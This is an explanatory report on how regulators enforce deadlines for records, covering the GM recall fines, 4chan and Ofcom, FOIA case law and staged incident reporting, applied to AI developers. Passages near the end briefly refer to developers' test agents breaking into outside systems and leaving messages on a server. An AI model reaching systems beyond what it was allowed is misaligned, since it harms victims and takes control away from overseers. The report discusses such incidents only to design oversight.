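In February 2014 GM began recalling cars with faulty ignition switches, a defect linked to at least 13 deaths. To find out why the company had taken more than a decade to act, NHTSA sent it 107 questions on 4 March, with answers due by 3 April. GM said it had answered nearly 65% by the deadline, according to Fox Business' *NHTSA Fines GM for Late Response to Questions*.

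NHTSA usually gave manufacturers more time if they kept sending documents, but this time it fined GM $7,000 a day from 4 April. *28K and counting* (Korosec, 2014) reported that NHTSA also warned it might ask the Justice Department to sue. According to Business Insider's *Feds Hit GM With $28,000 Fine For Not Answering Recall Questions*, GM replied that it had already produced nearly 300,000 pages and that NHTSA had agreed to later dates for some documents.

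GM settled in May. NHTSA's *Consent Order* required GM to finish answering 12 of the 107 questions under oath and gave it 90 days to produce the remaining customer complaints and field reports covered by three other questions. At most 15 questions were therefore still open, down from about 37 on the day of the deadline.

The daily fine was to continue until GM handed over a report by Anton Valukas, a lawyer it had hired to investigate the delay. GM delivered the report on 5 June, 25 days before the last date the order allowed. It would pay about $430,000 in daily fines, according to Business Insurance's *Safety regulators end daily fines for GM on switch recall*. Counting every day from 4 April to 5 June gives 63 days and a total of $441,000.

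Most of the information did arrive, but the fine was probably a minor reason. GM's revenue in 2013 was about $155 billion, so it took in $7,000 about every second and a half. It also faced hearings in Congress, a possible lawsuit and intense publicity about the deaths. NHTSA may have gained more from announcing that GM was late than from the money. The fine stopped when the Valukas report arrived, although GM still had until August to send the last of the complaints and field reports.

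In the same settlement, GM paid $35 million for reporting the defect to NHTSA too late. Manufacturers have five working days to report a safety defect, and GM admitted missing that deadline. This fine was about 80 times as large as the one for the late answers. A 2015 law tripled the maximum daily fine to $21,000, which would still have been trivial for GM.

### 4chan and the missing risk assessment

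In April 2025 Ofcom demanded a copy of the risk assessment that 4chan had to make under Britain's Online Safety Act. 4chan didn't reply, and it also ignored a second request, for its worldwide revenue. Ofcom issued a provisional finding against it in August, and two weeks later 4chan sued the regulator in Washington to block enforcement, according to Katten's *Lessons learnt from Ofcom's first enforcement of the Online Safety Act*.

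Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) records that on 13 October Ofcom imposed the £20,000 fine and gave 4chan a last chance to supply both items, or face a further penalty of £100 a day for up to 60 days. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) reports that the daily penalty reached its £6,000 maximum. It would have stopped early if 4chan had answered both requests, so at least one answer was still missing in mid-December, eight months after the first request. Ofcom refused to disclose whether 4chan had paid.

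In March 2026 Ofcom found that 4chan had still not carried out an adequate risk assessment. The document Ofcom wanted may never have existed, in which case a fine for withholding it could at most have pushed 4chan to write one. Ofcom hasn't announced any reply from 4chan about its revenue either. If a company won't disclose its revenue, a regulator can't easily calculate a fine based on 10% of it.

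Ofcom then fined 4chan another £520,000 for three failures, including the missing assessment, plus daily penalties of up to £800 combined, ending no later than 1 June. It can also ask a court to make payment companies and internet providers cut off a service, which could hurt 4chan even if Ofcom can't collect the fines from an American company.

OpenAI and Anthropic would find it much harder to ignore a European fine, because they sell to European customers and the Commission could eventually restrict their models in that market. The 4chan case mainly shows that small fines do little against a company that doesn't intend to cooperate and has few assets within the regulator's reach.

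### Penalties that grow during a court challenge

A daily penalty is most open to abuse when the company has a reasonable objection. If the penalty keeps growing while judges consider the case, the company may have to comply with a demand it would have defeated in court.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961) concerned the FTC's penalty for late special reports. The FTC was investigating St. Regis's purchases of other businesses and had sought information for more than two years, with mixed success. In 1959 it ordered a series of special reports. St. Regis answered some questions and refused others, including a request for its own copies of reports to the Census Bureau. The bureau's form promised that nobody would use those reports for "taxation, investigation or regulation".

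The government sued for the missing answers and the penalty of $100 a day. St. Regis still had 63 questions to answer in the two orders sent directly to it. The trial judge ordered answers to 53 and rejected the other 10 as unenforceable. He refused to impose the penalty because the FTC's orders were partly defective, but the appeals court imposed it and the Supreme Court agreed. The penalty ran for about 570 days, from 30 days after the first notice of default until the Supreme Court suspended it in February 1961. The total was roughly $57,000, which would be almost $400,000 at today's daily rate.

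St. Regis argued that it had no way to test the orders without accumulating penalties. The Court rejected this argument because the company hadn't tried to test them. After the notice of default, St. Regis could have asked a court to declare its rights before the penalty began. Once the government sued, it could have asked the trial judge to suspend the penalty. The Court left open what would happen if a company asked for a suspension and didn't get one.

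Three justices dissented. They thought it wrong to penalize a company for raising a serious objection in good faith, and the census dispute supports them. Another appeals court had ruled that companies could keep their copies secret, and even the government's chief lawyer before the Supreme Court agreed. The majority replied that St. Regis had also refused to answer many other valid questions. A developer that disputes one part of a demand should therefore answer the rest, or it will seem to be using a good objection to delay everything.

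The problem is smaller when only a court can punish a refusal. In *Reisman v. Caplin* (1964), lawyers for a couple under tax investigation sued to stop the tax authority from getting papers held by an accounting firm. The U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the suit because the authority couldn't force the accountants to hand over anything without going to court, where they could raise any objection. The accountants didn't risk prosecution for resisting in good faith, and would be in contempt only if they disobeyed the judge.

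This protection is one reason a company normally can't sue first. In 1966 a federal appeals court held that *Reisman* controlled a suit that the brewer Anheuser-Busch had brought against the FTC without waiting for the agency to go to court, according to the opinion on Justia. A developer with a civil investigative demand can therefore usually wait for the FTC to act. A developer that misses the date for a special report has 30 days after the notice of default to go to court, and after *St. Regis* it would be foolish not to do so.

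Companies in Europe have an intermediate degree of protection. An AI Act request stays binding during a lawsuit unless a judge suspends it, but no fixed daily penalty builds up. A developer that loses after two years in court risks having the Commission count those years as part of the infringement.

### Who may impose a fine in the United States

The European Commission can investigate a developer, decide that it broke the law and set the fine. Congress would have difficulty giving an American AI regulator the same combination of powers. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury trial in many civil cases. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that this right prevented the Securities and Exchange Commission from imposing civil penalties for securities fraud in its own proceedings, without a jury.

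In June 2026 the Court explained how agencies can still issue penalties. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ordered four phone companies to pay about $196 million in total for failing to protect customers' location data. The Court held, eight to one, that these orders were constitutional because they weren't binding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). If a company refuses to pay, the Justice Department must sue within five years and prove the case to a jury, which gives no weight to the FCC's findings. Meanwhile the company owes no interest, and the FCC can't hold the unpaid order against it.

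The decision probably makes FCC orders easier to ignore. The phone companies paid first and then challenged the orders in appeals courts, but a company may now wait to see whether the Justice Department sues. The department could decline to sue because it has too few lawyers or other priorities. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could make an agency less dependent on the department by letting the agency bring its own cases in court.

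These rulings shouldn't affect the FTC's penalty for late special reports, because the government already has to sue to collect it. California also has to sue to collect penalties under SB 53, and the Seventh Amendment doesn't apply to state courts anyway. The rulings also don't affect contempt fines that a judge uses to make a company obey an existing order.

If Congress let an AI regulator directly fine developers for missing a deadline to hand over records, the government could argue that no jury is needed because the duty has no close equivalent in the common law. The Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies enforce such duties without a jury, and a duty to send run logs by a certain date looks much less like a common-law claim than securities fraud does. But *Jarkesy* treated the purpose of the penalty as the most important factor, and a fine for lateness is plainly meant to punish.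 Congress could avoid the dispute by copying the FCC's system, but the regulator would then have to wait for a trial before it could force a developer to pay.

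## Expedited processing and deadlines imposed on agencies

Penalties can make a developer hand over its records sooner, but they don't make officials read them or inform the public any faster. American law sets separate time limits for agencies, and some come with expedited processing, which moves an urgent request ahead of others in the queue.

Expedited processing mostly speeds up agencies' responses to records requests, so it gives regulators no power over OpenAI or Anthropic. The main law that provides for it, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), lets anyone request records that a federal agency holds. It doesn't cover run logs that exist only on a developer's servers, so a regulator needs a formal demand, such as a subpoena, to get them. FOIA is still a useful comparison because American judges have spent fifty years deciding how an organisation with too many documents must respond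 to someone who needs them urgently.

### The time limits in the Freedom of Information Act

An agency normally has 20 working days to decide whether it will comply with a request. It can give itself ten more in "unusual circumstances", such as when it must collect records from several offices, read a very large number of them or consult another agency.

A requester may ask for expedited processing by showing a "compelling need". The Department of Justice's *Ensuring Timely Determinations on Requests for Expedited Processing* describes two ways to do this. Anyone can show that delay could reasonably be expected to put a person's life or physical safety in imminent danger. Someone whose main work is informing the public, such as a journalist, can instead show an urgent need to tell people about something the federal government has done or is alleged to have done. The requester must certify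 that the statement of need is true.

Agencies may add their own grounds for expediting requests. The Justice Department also expedites them when delay would cause someone to lose substantial due process rights, or when a matter of exceptional media interest raises questions about the government's integrity.

The agency has ten calendar days to decide whether to expedite a request and to tell the requester. If it agrees, it must process the request "as soon as practicable", but the Act sets no specific number of days.

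Suppose a journalist's request about an AI incident reaches an agency on Monday 7 December 2026. The agency must rule on expedited processing by 17 December. Its ordinary deadline for deciding whether to release the records is 6 January 2027, or 21 January with the extension. If it grants expedited processing, the request moves ahead of others, but the agency has no new deadline to meet.

### Why the FBI could make people wait

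The time limits Congress first set in 1974 were shorter, at ten working days, and the FBI fell behind almost immediately. In October 1975 a group called Open America asked for all files on the role of L. Patrick Gray, a former acting FBI director, in the Watergate scandal. The FBI already had 5,137 requests waiting. A trial judge gave the government 30 days to produce the documents or justify withholding them.

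The D.C. Circuit reversed that order in *Open America, et al. v. the Watergate Special Prosecution Force, et al* (Wilkey, 1976). It held that the statutory time limits become "not mandatory but directory" when an agency faces far more requests than Congress expected, lacks the resources to answer them in time, and is working diligently. The agency may then answer requests in the order they arrived, except where a requester shows exceptional need or urgency, which Open America had not done.

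The court relied on detailed evidence of the FBI's workload. The FBI had 191 headquarters employees working only on these requests. The team handling Open America's request had 33 earlier projects in progress and had found over 38,000 pages that needed careful review. A congressional committee had predicted that the new rules would cost all federal agencies a combined $100,000 a year, but the FBI alone expected to spend about $2.7 million in 1976.

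Judge Wilkey also worried that people already waiting would be pushed back if any lawsuit moved a request to the front of the line. Agencies would serve people in the order they sued, and those who couldn't afford a lawyer would fall behind. Urgent requests would get stuck among ordinary ones that had moved ahead through lawsuits.

Judge Leventhal agreed with the result but not with this broad reasoning. FOIA Wiki's *Open America Stays* quotes his objection that requesters would now have to prove urgency, when the government should have to prove exceptional circumstances. Congress partly accepted the point in 1996. It raised the ordinary limit to 20 working days and stopped agencies from using a predictable workload to excuse delay unless they are making reasonable progress on their backlogs. Courts may also consider whether the requester refused a reasonable offer to narrow the request or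 set a different schedule.

### Courts that set dates

The 1996 amendments also created the right to expedited processing, but a decade passed before a court explained what agencies had to do once they granted it. On 16 December 2005, *The New York Times* revealed that the National Security Agency was eavesdropping inside the United States without warrants. That day, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit, asked four Justice Department offices for related records. All four agreed to expedite the requests, but none said when it would finish.

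EPIC sued, and the Justice Department argued that it had met its duty by moving the requests to the front of the line. Judge Henry Kennedy of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this argument in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Justice* (2006), reasoning that it would be absurd if an urgent request could lawfully take longer than an ordinary one. An agency that misses the 20-working-day deadline on an expedited request is therefore presumed to be too slow and must produce evidence that it couldn't have gone faster. Kennedy put this burden on the agency because only it knew how long the work would take.

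The Justice Department offered no such evidence. It said only that the requests were broad and involved classified documents. It also warned that haste could lead staff to release protected material by mistake. Kennedy took the risk seriously but found the warning too vague to justify more delay. He gave the department 20 days to finish processing and 30 days to supply an index of what it was withholding and why. The order was manageable partly because three of the four offices had handled no expedited requests in 2004, and the fourth had handled two.

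For larger collections, judges have often ordered agencies to process a fixed number of pages by each deadline. In a separate EPIC case about the Patriot Act, a surveillance law, a judge found the FBI's work "unnecessarily slow and inefficient" and ordered it to process 1,500 pages every 15 days. In 2007 another judge gave the FBI a monthly quota for records about its misuse of national security letters, which it uses to demand customer data from companies without a warrant. In 2017 the FBI offered the documentary maker Nina Seavey 500 pages a month from about 102,000 pages on the movement against the Vietnam War. That would have taken 17 years, and the judge ordered the FBI to work at a pace that would take three.

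| Records | Order | Average pages a day |
|---|---|---|
| Energy policy, 2002 | Most of 7,500 pages in 32 days | Up to 234 |
| Energy policy, 2002 | More than 6,000 pages in 60 days | At least 100 |
| Patriot Act, 2005 | 1,500 pages every 15 days | 100 |
| National security letters, 2007 | 2,500 pages every 30 days | 83 |
| Vietnam War protests, 2017 | 2,850 pages a month | About 95 |

Other requesters have failed to get deadlines. In September 2007 a judge refused to order the FBI to start releasing records about a large investigative database within 20 days (*Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2007). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had also asked for 2,500 pages every 30 days, according to the Department of Justice's reply (2007).

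EPIC lost a later case, *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Justice* (2014). It had requested surveillance records in October 2013, and the Justice Department agreed to expedite the request but had not responded after 42 working days. This time the department explained that it had many other expedited requests and that the material was classified. The court denied EPIC's request for a 20-day order, according to a case summary on Midpage. An agency that can describe its workload is in a much stronger position to oppose a deadline than one that only calls a request broad.

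Another reason for the change was probably *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Federal Election Commission* (Kavanaugh, 2013). The D.C. Circuit held that agencies have 20 working days to make a "determination", not to hand over documents. To make a determination, the agency must gather and review the records, tell the requester which it will release and which it will withhold, give reasons, and explain how to appeal. Promising to send documents at some point isn't enough. The agency must then release the records promptly, which the court took to mean within days or a few weeks in most cases.

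The elections commission received the request in March 2011 and had sent nothing when the requester sued on 23 May. It then produced 835 pages in three batches by 23 June. The court said the "penalty" for missing a deadline is that the requester can sue without first appealing to the agency. The agency pays no daily fine for being late. A judge supervises its progress once the requester sues, and can allow more time in exceptional circumstances.

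### Response times in 2025

Federal agencies received a record 1,707,197 requests in the year to September 2025, about 14% more than the year before, according to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). They took an average of 49 days to answer simple requests, up from 23 days ten years earlier. About a quarter of complex requests took longer than 100 days. The number of overdue requests rose 27% to 339,671.

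Agencies did better at deciding whether to expedite, ruling on 91% of these applications within the ten days allowed. The average was 25 days because some decisions came extremely late. These figures don't include the time that applicants granted priority then waited for records.

Losing staff made the backlog worse. At 25 large agencies, the number of full-time FOIA staff fell by 16% in a year, according to *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report* (2026) from OGIS, the office that oversees agencies' FOIA compliance. Across the whole government, each full-time worker handled about 339 requests in 2025, up from 266 in 2024. Agencies completed more work than ever but still fell further behind. A deadline can't fix this kind of delay without more staff or fewer requests.

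An agency may respond promptly and still release few or no records. Agencies found no records for about 30% of the requests they closed, and they released records in full for fewer than 10%.

In older guidance, the Department of Justice acknowledged that giving one person priority makes others wait, and told agencies to assess applications for expedited processing carefully for that reason. If agencies granted every application, no applicant would have priority over another. Another of the department's guides put threats to life or safety first.

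### Suing over other kinds of delay

FOIA covers only requests for records. When an agency is slow to finish an investigation, settle a complaint or write a rule, people can turn to the Administrative Procedure Act. It requires agencies to conclude matters within a "reasonable time" and lets courts compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed.

The usual test comes from *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (Edwards, 1984), often called *TRAC*. In 1979 consumer groups had asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) whether the telephone company AT&T had earned more than the permitted return and owed its customers money. The FCC collected comments that year and then took no action for almost five years, missing several dates it had given Congress. The D.C. Circuit drew six considerations from earlier cases:

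- a "rule of reason" governs how long an agency may take
- a timetable set by Congress can show what is reasonable
- delay is less tolerable when it threatens human health and welfare than when only money is at stake
- the court should consider what other work would suffer if the agency hurried
- it should also consider who is harmed by the delay, and how badly
- an agency can be unreasonably slow without acting in bad faith

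The court didn't apply these factors to the FCC, which was promising to act soon. Instead, it gave the FCC 30 days to say when it would resolve the disputes and required a progress report every 60 days. The FCC had proposed June 1985 for one of the disputes. The court suspected the agency could finish months earlier and told it to explain why it needed so long.

A statutory deadline makes it easier to win a lawsuit over an agency's delay, but how much easier depends on the court. The federal appeals court in Denver held in 1999 that when an agency misses an absolute deadline, judges must order it to act. The D.C. Circuit treats the deadline as one factor among several. In 1991 it refused to order the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to meet a 180-day limit for reviewing generic drugs, even though the agency had missed it, because an order would only have moved one manufacturer ahead of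 others. Judges have even less freedom to order faster action when Congress has deliberately set no deadline. In *Heckler v. Day* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that judges couldn't impose a general deadline for deciding disability claims after Congress had declined to set one.

People who want a regulator to act on AI can also rely on a deadline with some agencies but not others. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator that investigated Tesla, has 120 days by law to grant or deny a petition asking it to investigate a vehicle defect. The FTC has no similar deadline for deciding what to do with the records it demanded from OpenAI and Anthropic. Hugging Face could ask the FTC to hurry but would have little chance of forcing it to act through the courts, since judges rarely make an agency bring an enforcement case.

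Agencies met fewer than half of the rulemaking deadlines Congress set for them between 1995 and 2014 and missed more than 1,400, according to Scott Atherley's count in the R Street Institute's *Study*. He blamed unrealistic dates and the lack of consequences for missing them. Congress can also press agencies through letters, hearings and funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*.

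### Whether deadlines lower quality

Deadlines speed agencies up, though not by much. Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, assembled data on federal agency actions and compared those with deadlines to those without. They described the effect on speed as "modest". The comparison may understate the effect, because Congress tends to set deadlines for more important actions, which probably take longer anyway.

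Agencies working to a deadline also appear to take procedural shortcuts. Gersen and O'Connell found a link between deadlines and interim final rules, which an agency can put into force before considering public comments. Courts sometimes excuse an agency that skips a required step because of a deadline, which may encourage other agencies to do the same. Deadlines also draw staff away from work without them. Their warning about lower-quality decisions is mostly an inference from these changes, since the quality of a rule is hard to measure.

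Drug approvals provide a more direct test, because an unsafe medicine may later need a warning or be withdrawn. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to fund the FDA's reviews, and the FDA has promised faster decisions in return. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. By 2008 the FDA's target was to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. No law required the FDA to meet the target, but it had good reason to try, since Congress had to renew the fees every few years.

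Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined the effect of these targets in a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared later safety problems among drugs that the FDA had approved in the two months before a deadline with those among drugs it had approved at other times. Carpenter told the Harvard News Office (2008) that many approvals came "right up against the deadline".

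Drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of getting a serious new warning on the label. Both estimates were very imprecise because such events are rare. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the true difference could have been small or very large.

The FDA rejected the finding and immediately began preparing a rebuttal, according to the Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?*. FDA staff then wrote to the journal that the link disappeared when they corrected errors in the data. Carpenter's team made corrections but maintained that the link remained. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues published a larger analysis that again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

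Rushing is only one possible explanation. Reviewers may approve straightforward drugs early and spend all the available time on difficult ones, so the drugs they approve last would be riskier even without a deadline. The later study's evidence that deadlines disrupted discussion late in the review makes rushing more plausible, but researchers couldn't assign deadlines to drugs at random.

The finding applies best to investigative work that requires judgment, and much less to copying run logs. A developer that must explain an incident's cause on a short deadline may settle for the first plausible account, much as a reviewer may settle for an incomplete safety assessment. Both studies also concern agencies, which usually want to make the right decision. A developer facing penalties may instead want to reveal as little as possible, and extra time could help it prepare an answer that does so.

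### What could carry over to AI developers

Regulators could borrow the requirement to justify urgency. A demand for run logs within five days would be more persuasive if an official certified that a developer's agents might still have access to a hospital's servers, or that a contractor would delete its network records the following week. The official should have to give a separate reason for each urgent item, because otherwise a regulator could use one real emergency to justify a five-day deadline for years of internal messages.

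Giving priority to a narrow set of records would also help. By the time of *Open America*, the FBI was separating simple requests from large projects so that the simple ones didn't have to wait behind the large ones. A regulator can do the same within a single demand by putting the logs of one known attack ahead of a search for similar cases.

For the larger search, the regulator could set deadlines for successive batches, as the courts did. A quota of runs would work better than a quota of pages, because one agent's run may contain 2,000 actions and another ten. In the earlier example of 7,050 flagged runs, the 20 reviewers could finish 2,400 every ten working days, so the regulator would have everything after three batches.

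Judge Kennedy's approach to proof would also suit AI developers, because only a developer knows how its logs are stored and how fast its staff can review them. If a developer misses a reasonable deadline, the regulator could presume the delay is unjustified unless the developer supplies figures to justify it. Progress reports like those the D.C. Circuit required from the FCC would let officials check those figures during the work.

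Other parts of the law on agencies make sense only for agencies. The FBI had thousands of requests to answer before Open America's, and its budget depended on Congress. OpenAI has received demands from several regulators, but it doesn't have to answer thousands of earlier requests, and it can decide to hire more reviewers. Judges also hesitate to rearrange an agency's work because elected politicians assigned it. Judges have less reason to defer to a company that puts its engineers on a new product instead of an investigation.

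AI developers should also face stronger consequences for missing a deadline than agencies do. When an agency is late, a FOIA requester can sue sooner, but the same remedy would add little for a regulator, which can usually go to court anyway once a company misses a deadline.

### Fast reports that stay secret

Records that a developer gives a regulator quickly may still be slow to reach the public. The FTC Act exempts from FOIA material that companies supply under a civil investigative demand. A journalist could therefore obtain expedited processing from the FTC and still receive none of OpenAI's run logs.

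California's SB 53 has a similar effect. The state's Public Records Act normally gives agencies ten days to decide whether to release a record, but SB 53 exempts the incident reports that developers send to the Office of Emergency Services. According to the text on CounselStack, it also exempts developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use and reports from employees who raise safety concerns. The office could therefore meet the ten-day deadline by refusing a request for an incident report.

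The exemption also covers incident reports from members of the public. If the researchers who discovered OpenAI's agents on the German wiki had reported them to California, nobody else could have used the records law to get the state's copy. The researchers could still have published their own findings, as they did. A developer can also publish its own report, so the exemption keeps that report secret only as long as the developer chooses not to release it.

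State officials may forward a report to the federal government, where FOIA could cover the copy. The federal agency might withhold it as confidential business information, but would have to justify that under federal law because California's exemption applies only to the state's own records act. SB 53 does not require the state to forward the report, however, and sets no deadline for doing so.

Most people will have to rely on the office's anonymised yearly summaries. If a developer reports an incident in February 2027, the public may have to wait until January 2028 for a summary that includes it. The proposed 48-hour reporting deadline wouldn't make that summary come out any sooner.

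## Preservation orders, staged deadlines and rolling production

A regulator can set a separate fixed deadline for each part of its request. It can tell a developer on the first day to keep its records, ask for a short notice within a few days, and collect the logs and explanations later. The developer can then hand over the 700 test runs that investigators need first before it has finished checking all 100,000. Nuclear plants, carmakers and companies that lose personal data already report this way, with mixed results.

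### The order to keep Grok's records

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X used its AI chatbot, Grok, to undress people, including children, in photographs. On 8 January 2026 the European Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of the year. The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* called this a preventive measure to ensure that the Commission could get the documents if it needed them. The Commission did not open an investigation into the images until later that month.

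X could obey at once because it didn't have to find, read or redact anything. The Commission could also act quickly because it had a similar order to build on. It extended a 2025 order about X's algorithms and the spread of illegal content, according to Free Malaysia Today's *EU orders Musk's Grok AI to keep data after nudes outcry* (2026). A regulator that waits until it can write a precise request may find that the records are gone, but an order to keep records can be broad without burdening the company much.

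However, officials saw none of the documents under the order and had no easy way to check that X was keeping them all. The order also could not recover anything X had deleted before 8 January, or produce records X had never made. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. She argues that X had to assess Grok because it is either part of X's service or closely tied to it. A missing assessment may help the Commission's case, but officials can only be sure it is missing after asking X to produce it.

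The investigation was still pending when Vergnolle published her analysis on 3 December, and the order expires on 31 December unless the Commission extends it again. An order that lasted until the investigation closed would be safer.

A broad order can also make a company keep data it should delete. In May 2025, during the copyright dispute over ChatGPT logs, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had erased. The order affected huge numbers of people with no connection to the case, and OpenAI had to keep preserving new conversations until late September. Logs of internal hacking tests raise far fewer privacy problems, so a regulator investigating such tests should name them in its order and exclude ordinary customers' conversations.

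The cost of storage is seldom a good reason to object to a preservation order. The 50 petabytes that OpenAI was searching in September would cost about $1 million a month to keep, at a typical online storage price of about $20 per terabyte a month. The search itself reportedly cost about $1 million every two days.

A more serious weakness of preservation orders is that they arrive after the regulator hears of the incident. OpenAI's staff wiped the messages that agents had left on a server in early July, before any authority knew there was something to preserve. Even after the disclosure, the EU's AI Office had no express power to make OpenAI keep the records of a model that never became part of a product.

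An automatic duty to preserve records would cover this gap. Proposed American rules on cyber incidents, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026), would require organisations to keep the records of a reported incident for two years. The duty would begin when the organisation reasonably believed an incident had occurred. A similar rule would require AI developers to copy an affected server before rebuilding it, which needn't delay containment much.

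### How other industries stage their reports

The four systems in this table all separate the first notice from later detail, but they allow very different amounts of time.

| Events | First notice | Later stages | Clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plant events | 1, 4 or 8 hours, depending on urgency | Written report within 60 days | Emergency declared, or event occurs or comes to light |
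| US crashes involving automated driving | 5 days for serious crashes (1 day before June 2025) | Monthly reports of minor crashes by self-driving vehicles | Company receives notice of the crash |
| EU personal data breaches | 72 hours | Missing details in phases, without undue further delay | Organisation becomes aware |
| US critical infrastructure cyber incidents (not yet in force) | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | Supplemental reports when new information appears | Reasonable belief, or payment |

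Nuclear operators must phone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within an hour of declaring an emergency. They have four or eight hours to report less urgent events, such as an automatic reactor shutdown. They must keep the line open if the NRC asks. Operators don't need to know the cause of an event before they call. The call lets officials decide whether to send inspectors or warn other authorities.

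The written report must explain the event's cause and safety consequences and list similar earlier events. In 2000 the NRC extended the deadline for it from 30 to 60 days so that engineers could finish their analysis and send fewer corrections. Operators can also withdraw a phoned notice, and regularly do, if they later find that the event wasn't reportable. The NRC has decades of experience with early notices that sometimes prove unnecessary, though the periods may change because President Trump ordered a rewrite of its rules in 2025.

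The road-safety regulator, NHTSA, initially set much shorter deadlines for automated driving. Its 2021 order gave companies one day to report a serious crash and required an update on the tenth day. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of both reports, although it had video of the crash. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and it later agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report.

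Cruise's account was no better after nine extra days. The video would have shown NHTSA what the written reports omitted, which is a good reason to collect existing records soon after the first notice. In June 2025 NHTSA gave companies five days to file the first report of a serious crash. It also stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes involving driver-assistance systems, to concentrate on more important ones. Five days is still a tight limit for a company whose data collection doesn't work, as Tesla showed when it filed reports months late.

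Under EU privacy law, an organisation has 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If it needs longer, it must explain the delay when it reports. It can send details later, since the regulator first needs to know whether people are at risk and whether anyone has warned them.

Regulators have fined companies for reporting late. The Dutch authority fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a 2019 breach 22 days after the deadline. Twitter's case depended on when the company knew about a software bug. A contractor heard about the bug on 26 December 2018, but Twitter's Irish company didn't report it until 8 January, a delay Twitter blamed on holiday staffing. The Irish regulator held that the company should have known by 3 January at the latest and fined it €450,000. An AI developer that hires an outside evaluator could easily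 lose a week in the same way.

The fourth system comes from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. According to Mondaq's *What CIRCIA Means For The Nation's Critical Infrastructure*, the act is meant to let the government warn the next utility before the same attackers reach it. The 72-hour reporting period therefore starts when an organisation has a factual basis for believing that a reportable incident occurred, even if a forensic investigation hasn't confirmed it.

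Nobody has to report under that law yet. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) missed its statutory deadline of October 2025 for writing the final rule, then its own targets of May and September 2026. It sent the rule to the White House on 1 October, and the rule was still under review there on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. There is therefore no evidence yet on how many of the roughly 316,000 organisations the rule may cover will report late.

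The delay shows how hard it is to define an incident. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that officials still had no settled definition four years after the law passed, and predicts that the phrase "critical safety incident" will cause similar trouble for AI. CISA's voluntary reporting form is now more detailed and uses standard terms for attackers' methods so that staff can link related attacks. Standard terms for the behaviour of AI agents might have helped officials connect the German wiki with the Hugging Face breach.

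### An example schedule for an AI incident

Suppose again that a developer's agents break into a web-hosting company during a test. On Monday 7 December 2026 the developer realises that its own agents were responsible. It knows of 700 runs that reached the victim's systems, and another 100,000 runs in the same series had internet access. A regulator could use the following schedule. The periods are illustrative, and no law sets them.

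| Stage | Due date | What the developer does or supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation | Monday 7 December | Stops deletion, copies affected servers before rebuilding them, tells contractors to keep their records |
| Factual notice | Thursday 10 December | What happened, when staff noticed, which models and victims, whether any agent still has access, what remains unknown |
| Existing records | Thursday 17 December | Original logs of the 700 runs, test settings, exact model versions |
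| Wider search | 24 December, 11 January and 15 January | Relevant runs among the other 100,000, in three batches |
| Causal analysis | Friday 5 February | Causes, evidence for each, corrections to earlier stages, questions still open |

Preservation can start on the first day because it requires no judgement about which records matter. If the developer deletes old logs on a schedule, it will erase another day of logs for each day that preservation is delayed.

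Seventy-two hours should be enough for the notice. Anthropic identified three incidents within a day of starting its July review, and OpenAI told Hugging Face about its role one day after its staff made the connection. In Europe, hundreds of organisations a day already face the same limit for data breaches. Developers shouldn't have to state a cause in the notice, because neither company could have explained it correctly in three days.

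The logs of the 700 known runs already exist, so ten days should be enough to copy them and set up secure access for investigators. A full privacy review could take 23 working days if the runs are long, so the regulator should accept the originals under secure conditions first and redacted copies later. It should ask for the actual network settings as well as the written test plan, because the two may differ, as they did in Anthropic's incidents.

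The wider search will take longer. If software needs three days to scan the 100,000 runs and flags 5% of them, 20 reviewers spending half an hour on each flagged run could read 2,400 of the 5,000 every ten working days. They would finish the first batch by 24 December and the second by 11 January, allowing for Christmas and New Year. The last 200 would take less than two days, and the reviewers could spend the remaining time checking a sample of runs that the software hadn't flagged.

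In rolling production, the developer hands over records in dated batches. If the developer chooses the order, it could send records of harmless runs first and damaging ones last while still meeting every deadline. The regulator should therefore decide what comes first, such as any run in which an agent reached an outside system. With the last batch, the developer should certify what it searched and how, because records can be missing even when every batch arrives on time.

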